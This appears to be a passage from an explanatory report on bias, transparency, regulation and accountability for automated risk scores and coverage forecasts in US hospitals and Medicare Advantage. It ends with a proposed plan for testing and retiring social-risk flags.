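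In a February 2024 memo, CMS told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must consider the individual patient's condition, medical history and physician's recommendations.

The memo therefore prohibits the practice the plaintiffs allege, but a violation would be hard to detect. A medical director swayed by a forecast could cite the same Medicare criteria as one who had never seen it. Patients can't easily tell either, because they receive a standard notice when coverage of a nursing facility stay ends and, as UnitedHealth Group acknowledges, get a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

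CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage plans in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025. In 2026 it began a pilot to collect more detailed data on prior authorization, and it expects to require such data starting in 2027. The federal government is separately testing AI tools for prior authorization of a limited set of services in traditional Medicare.

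Two senators have asked for information that bears more directly on the Lokken dispute. In a 2026 letter published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they asked Humana how long patients had been in nursing facilities before the insurer moved to end coverage, how often patients won their appeals, and how soon the insurer tried again. CVS and UnitedHealthcare received similar letters.

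### When a forecast limits help

The same forecast can also help patients. If nH Predict indicates that a patient will need help washing after discharge, a coordinator can arrange home care, order safety equipment or look for other housing in advance. UnitedHealth Group describes such planning as one of the tool's purposes, and it resembles how Penn's software recommended post-acute care.

A mistake harms the patient much more when a forecast is used to limit care than when a flag prompts an offer of help. A patient wrongly flagged as needing food can turn down the help. If a forecast predicts too short a stay and the insurer follows it, the patient may have to choose between paying for the facility herself and going home before she can manage the stairs. Her only recourse is to appeal while she is still ill.

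Many of the flags in hospital trials did little because staff ignored them, but a coordinator who ignores a forecast of 17 days of care may be protecting a patient who needs 25. Rewarding staff for following the software could therefore strengthen a food program but weaken the main safeguard in a coverage program.

An insurer could avoid much of this risk by using predictions only to arrange help and approve care faster, but it would have a financial reason not to. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" of inpatient admissions and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought should be denied.

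## Bias, transparency and responsibility for automated risk scores

A hospital that buys or builds a risk score must decide what the score should predict, and a choice that looks reasonable can send help to the wrong patients. The best-known example comes from care management, in which nurses and other staff give extra help to people with complex illnesses.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

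*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for such programs. Similar software affected millions of people. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

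The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They usually do, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose two women both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees three specialists, and her care costs $15,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $9,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks the first woman higher, although the second has had less treatment and may need help more. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because both cost forecasts are correct.

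Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers combined cost with measures of health instead of relying on a single prediction such as future cost. This change did not require new data.

Hospitals now know to ask what a score predicts, and a federal anti-discrimination rule covers these tools, but no federal rule forbids using cost as a stand-in for need. Other common prediction targets have a similar flaw. A patient with no car and no insurance may stay at home when she gets worse, so a model trained on readmissions will rate people like her as low-risk. Penn's flag could miss her for the same reason, because it counted past admissions. The nH Predict forecasts have a similar weakness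 because they rest on past nursing facility stays.

### When a patient gets the neighborhood's average

Developers often add neighborhood data to a score because they have every patient's address but few patients' answers about money or food. The area deprivation index, for example, ranks small areas by income, education, employment and housing.

*Effects of neighborhood-level data on performance and algorithmic equity of a model* (2021) tested whether the index helps, using data on 1,316 Philadelphia residents discharged from Penn's hospitals after treatment for heart failure. Penn researchers fitted one model to clinical and demographic data and another to the same data plus the index, then compared the two on patients they had set aside. Adding the index made no significant difference to the accuracy of the predictions or to the gap between white and non-white patients.

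The model without the index had a Brier score of 0.13 overall, 0.12 for white patients and 0.13 for non-white patients. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a readmission, 0 for none), so lower is better. These low scores don't by themselves show that the model predicts well. If 15% of patients were readmitted, a model that gave everyone a 15% risk would also score about 0.13.

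Similar Brier scores can also hide unfairness. Suppose 15% of patients return in each of two groups, but the model gives everyone in the first group a risk of 20% and everyone in the second a risk of 10%. The Brier score is exactly 0.13 for both groups, yet a hospital that flagged patients above 15% would offer help to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. To find this kind of error, a hospital has to compare predicted and actual return rates within each group.

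The study was small and covered one city, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from neighborhood data. But there is a more basic reason for caution, which is that an area's average may not apply to a particular resident. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming it does the ecological fallacy.

Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year. Of the 1,000 who live in the poorest neighborhoods it serves, 30% have no way to get to a clinic. Among the other 9,000, 5% have the same problem. If software flags everyone from the poorest neighborhoods, it will correctly flag 300 patients and wrongly flag 700. It will also miss 450 patients who live elsewhere, more than it correctly flags.

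Bosch (2026), in *How community data can guide care without labeling patients*, recommends using community data to decide where to invest or whom to screen, then asking each patient what they need and want. A cluster of missed appointments in one neighborhood is a good reason to check the bus timetable, but it doesn't show why a particular patient missed an appointment. Bosch also warns against treating a blank answer about housing as evidence that the patient is housed, an easy mistake when software combines neighborhood and personal data.

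### What the anti-discrimination rule asks of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, as almost every US hospital does. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from the tools they use, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

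According to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, from another law firm, McDermott, the definition includes tools that are not automated, and the duty took effect on May 1, 2025. Fierce Healthcare reported that the definition also includes screening tools. A paper questionnaire about food, a rule that turns its answers into a flag, and a machine-learning readmission score could therefore all be covered if staff use them to make decisions about care.

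The rule requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Most readmission models use age, so hospitals should expect to check them. A flag that uses only a zip code might fall outside the duty to search, but a hospital still may not use it to discriminate. That ban matters because the cost score was still biased after race was removed from its inputs.

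Suppose a hospital finds that its food flag catches 70% of English-speaking patients who are short of food but only 40% of Spanish speakers, because nurses skip the questions when no interpreter is free. A Spanish version on a tablet would be a reasonable remedy, while removing patients' language from the record would only make the gap harder to see.

It is less clear how actively the government will enforce the rule. In 2025, the American College of Radiology reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had reorganized and taken down several online compliance resources. According to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce the 2024 rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, which a court had struck down. The duty to check decision tools for bias by race, age or disability seems to remain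 in force as of December 2026.

### The end of the federal label for predictive tools

To check a tool for bias, a hospital needs to know how the developer built it. Since January 2025, HHS's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required vendors of certified electronic record systems to supply that information for the predictive tools they offer. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing records.

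Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a physician's blog, describes the 31 "source attributes" that vendors had to provide. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, adds that vendors had to publish how they managed the tools' risks. The rule required access to the attributes for only a limited set of users, as Healthcare Dive reported when ONC issued it, so patients could not look them up for a score in their own record.

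ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes both of these requirements, the source attributes and the risk-management duty. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, so the old requirements still apply for about three weeks.

The final rule removes fewer requirements than ONC first proposed, but it still removes the AI labels. The law firm Reed Smith counted 34 of the 60 certification criteria marked for removal in the proposal, while *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14.

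ONC argues in the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lighter requirements will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency's case against the labels was that clinicians rarely opened them, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels, and some commenters pointed out that the labels mainly served the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software.

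The commenters have the better argument. Nurses don't need to read about training data during a shift, but someone at the hospital should read about it before the flags are used. ONC's reliance on the anti-discrimination rule is also partly circular, because hospitals need the vendor's information to comply with that rule. Hospitals can still ask for this information in a contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system can probably insist on getting it, but a small rural hospital with only one possible supplier may not be able to.

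### Which scores the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A law passed in 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support for health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze a medical image or a signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
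- It supports a professional's decision or makes a recommendation about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for the recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A food flag based on a patient's answer is probably not a medical device, because it identifies a practical problem rather than a disease. If it did count as one, it would easily pass on transparency, because anyone can see which answer triggered it. A readmission score that social workers use only to decide whom to call first also likely falls outside device regulation.

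The Boston model that estimates the risk of partner violence is a harder case. It avoids the bar on analyzing images because it uses the text of radiology reports, but a version that read the X-rays would not. The fourth condition could also be a problem, because the model converts notes into long lists of numbers that no doctor can check. The FDA's decision on whether to treat such a tool as a device may depend on how its developers present it, either as a way to diagnose injuries or as a prompt for a conversation.

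In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support. It said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The change matters more for treatment advice than for social-risk flags, most of which the agency was unlikely to review anyway. Nonalgorithmic is therefore right that the anti-discrimination rule will soon be the only federal safeguard for many of the scores described here.

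### Voluntary guidance in the US and legal duties in the EU

Guidance from a hospital accreditor fills part of the gap. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advise hospitals to give named people responsibility for AI, check tools for bias, test them locally, monitor them after launch and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. They also advise telling patients when AI directly affects their care.

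The AI guidance is sound, and a hospital that followed it would learn much of what the federal labels were meant to reveal. Hospitals must assess social needs to meet the Joint Commission's accreditation standards, but they can turn patients' answers into a score without following the guidance.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for some health care uses. It treats software as high-risk if a public body uses it to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Organizations that use such a system must keep its logs, tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and assign trained staff to oversee it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

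These duties would probably apply to a public hospital in the EU that used a score to decide who got publicly funded home care, but probably not to one that used a flag only to remind a nurse to ask about food. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for these uses until as late as December 2027. There is therefore little experience yet to show whether telling patients about a score changes what hospitals do.

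### Whether patients know and who gets their data

Most American patients probably don't know that software scores them. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets hospitals use patients' records for treatment and for running their services without asking permission each time. A hospital can therefore calculate a readmission score or search old notes for signs of homelessness without telling the patient. However, sharing records from addiction treatment programs generally requires written consent.

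The form that patients sign at the front desk usually confirms only that they received a privacy notice. It does not record consent to an automated risk score. The signature may soon disappear, according to *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026), an article by the pharmacists' association NCPA on new privacy rules that HHS published in November 2026. Patients would lose little, because few people learn much from a form they sign at check-in.

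A questionnaire gives patients more control than a predictive model, because they can decline to answer. But a woman who tells a nurse that she has run out of food may not realize that her answer will stay in the record, or that staff in other clinics will see it. The nurse could explain this in one sentence before asking. Some patients would then say less, but a hospital that gets more answers by withholding this information will lose patients' trust when they find out.

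Privacy becomes harder to protect once a hospital makes a referral. The hospital and its contractors must follow HIPAA, but a food bank or housing charity usually doesn't have to, so the patient depends on that organization's own policies. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the new rules also cover disclosures to social services. Easier sharing could spare patients from repeating their story to every agency, but it could also spread sensitive details further than they expect. For example, a food bank might learn that a patient was in the hospital after an overdose, when it needs only a name, an address and perhaps a list of allergies.

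Asking permission for each referral reduces the number of people who get help. In the two endocrinology clinics that offered a help desk, most patients with a need never signed the form that allowed staff to share their details. Some may have wanted help and given up on the paperwork. Letting patients agree verbally, with the nurse recording their consent, would protect them nearly as well and probably get help to more of them.

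### Correcting or removing a flag

Patients can ask to see their records. Pennic reports that the new rules will cut hospitals' deadline to respond from 30 calendar days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rules take effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO, and hospitals will have another 180 days, until about mid-July, to comply. The rules' definition of an electronic health record includes information that clinicians and staff consult, so it would seem to cover a stored flag.

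HIPAA also lets patients ask a hospital to correct an entry. The hospital can refuse if it believes the entry is accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Patients have no general right to have an entry deleted.

This process works reasonably well for facts, because a patient can point to an error such as a wrong answer about housing in her record. A prediction is harder to challenge, because an estimated 31% chance of readmission is not wrong just because the patient stayed well. She can correct a mistaken diagnosis that raised the score, but only if someone tells her the diagnosis was an input.

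A flag can also return after it has been corrected. Suppose a patient who found an apartment two years ago persuades the hospital to remove a homelessness flag. If the old note is still in the record, software that searches notes may flag him again the next morning. The hospital needs to store the correction where the software will check it, and give every social-risk flag an expiry date, as researchers have proposed for behavioral flags.

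### Who answers for an ignored flag or a wrong one

Federal rules make the hospital, not the software, responsible for discharge planning, whether or not it uses a flag. In a malpractice case, a US court would generally ask whether the clinician and the hospital took reasonable care. An ignored flag could become evidence against them because the record may show who opened it and when they closed it. A doctor may also be at fault for following a mistaken flag without examining the patient, but not for closing an irrelevant one.

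Whoever decides how many patients to flag should also be responsible for whether staff have time to respond. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year flags 18% of them, the same share as Penn's readmission rule. That is 3,600 flags a year, or about ten a day. If each takes a social worker an hour, the hospital needs two full-time social workers for the flags alone. If it has only one, its managers have in effect decided that half of the flags will get no response, and it would be unfair to blame the social worker for patients she had no time to see.

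Each flag also needs a named recipient. At Children's of Alabama, an answer that indicates a need for food goes to social work as a consult, so that department knows the case is waiting. If a flag appears on a screen that several people can see, each may assume that someone else has called a food pantry. Bosch describes the same problem after a referral, when a clinic, an insurer and a housing agency each think another is following up. Bosch recommends making one case manager responsible.

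When a flag is wrong, the cause determines who can fix it. The vendor should be responsible for coding errors and misleading claims about accuracy. The hospital should be responsible for its choice of cut-off, for using a score on patients it was not designed for, and for failing to notice that the score works badly in one group. The clinician remains responsible for the decision about the patient. Hospitals should set out these responsibilities in the purchase contract, because after an injury each party will have a reason to blame the others.

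A record of what staff did with each output makes such disputes easier to resolve. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare's test of AI in prior authorization. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the figure to 84%, approving more than half of the requests that the software had not. Without the record, nobody would know how much the human review mattered. The additional approvals don't prove that the software was wrong, since it may have been designed to pass uncertain cases to people.

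### How many hospitals check their models

A model that works well at one hospital can fail at another because their patients and record-keeping differ. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues examined 2023 survey data from 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their electronic record supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data, but only 44% had checked them for bias.

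In a later federal survey, about four in five hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 reported testing its accuracy, and about three in four reported testing it for bias, which suggests that checking had become more common. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could mean a careful study or a quick look at a vendor's chart. In the 2023 data, richer hospitals and members of larger systems were more likely to check. Now that the federal labels are gone, the hospitals that check least will also have less information from the vendor.

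### A test for a new flag

Before switching on a flag, a hospital can run it silently for a few months, as the researchers did with DIRECT. Staff outside the ward team can then interview a random sample of patients, including some whom the software did not flag. If they interview only flagged patients, they learn the positive predictive value but not how many people the flag misses. An interviewer who learns that a patient is hungry or in danger must still tell the ward.

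The sample has to be large enough to compare groups. To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital needs up to

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

patients with the need in each group. If one patient in ten has the need, that means interviewing about 960 people in each group. A small hospital can't do this alone but could pool its results with others that use the same software and ask the same questions.

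The hospital also has to decide which errors matter most, because a flag usually can't be equally accurate for two groups in every respect. Suppose 20% of patients in group A and 10% in group B are short of food. In both groups, the flag identifies 80% of those who are (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who aren't. Among 1,000 patients in each group, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 80 in group A, and correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90 in group B. So about 67% of flagged patients in group A are short of food, compared with 47% in group B. Equal sensitivity is the better goal for an offer of food, since a false alarm leads only to a short conversation, but the hospital should worry more about false alarms if the flag could prompt a report to child protection.

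After launch, the hospital should count useful responses, such as a conversation with the patient or a change to the discharge plan, not clicks that dismiss an alert. According to HIMSS, the certification rules that took effect in 2025 required software to be able to export users' feedback on an alert, along with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Hospitals should ask for that export in their contracts so they can calculate the response rate for each unit and patient group without new paperwork.

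Next, the hospital needs to find out whether patients got help. It can switch on the flag in some units before others, in random order, and phone patients from units with and without it two weeks after discharge. If 20% of patients with a need normally get help and the flag raises this to 30%, a trial that randomized individuals would need about 290 patients with a need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Randomizing whole units would take more patients, and detecting a realistic fall in readmissions would take many times as many. A single hospital should therefore judge its flag mainly by whether patients get help. It should also watch readmissions and deaths for signs of harm, and share its data with other hospitals to look for benefits in those outcomes.

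Before they see any results, staff should agree on when to switch off the flag, because people who have worked on a project for a year tend to find reasons to continue it. The thresholds below are invented, and each hospital would have to choose its own.

| What to measure | When | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false alarms in each patient group | Before launch, then yearly and after every update | Don't launch if sensitivity differs by more than 10 points between groups |
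| Share of flags with a useful response | Monthly | Redesign the flag if the share is below 30% after three months, and switch it off if it is still below 30% after six |
| Share of patients with a need who got help | Two weeks after discharge, with and without the flag | Switch off if a large enough comparison finds no worthwhile gain after a year |
| Readmissions, emergency visits and deaths | Quarterly, against units without the flag | Pause and investigate if patients do worse |

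One person should have the authority to apply these rules without the vendor's agreement. A hospital can switch off a flag and still help patients. If staff ignore the food alert, for example, the hospital can turn it off but keep the pantry open and have a nurse ask every patient about food on the day they leave.
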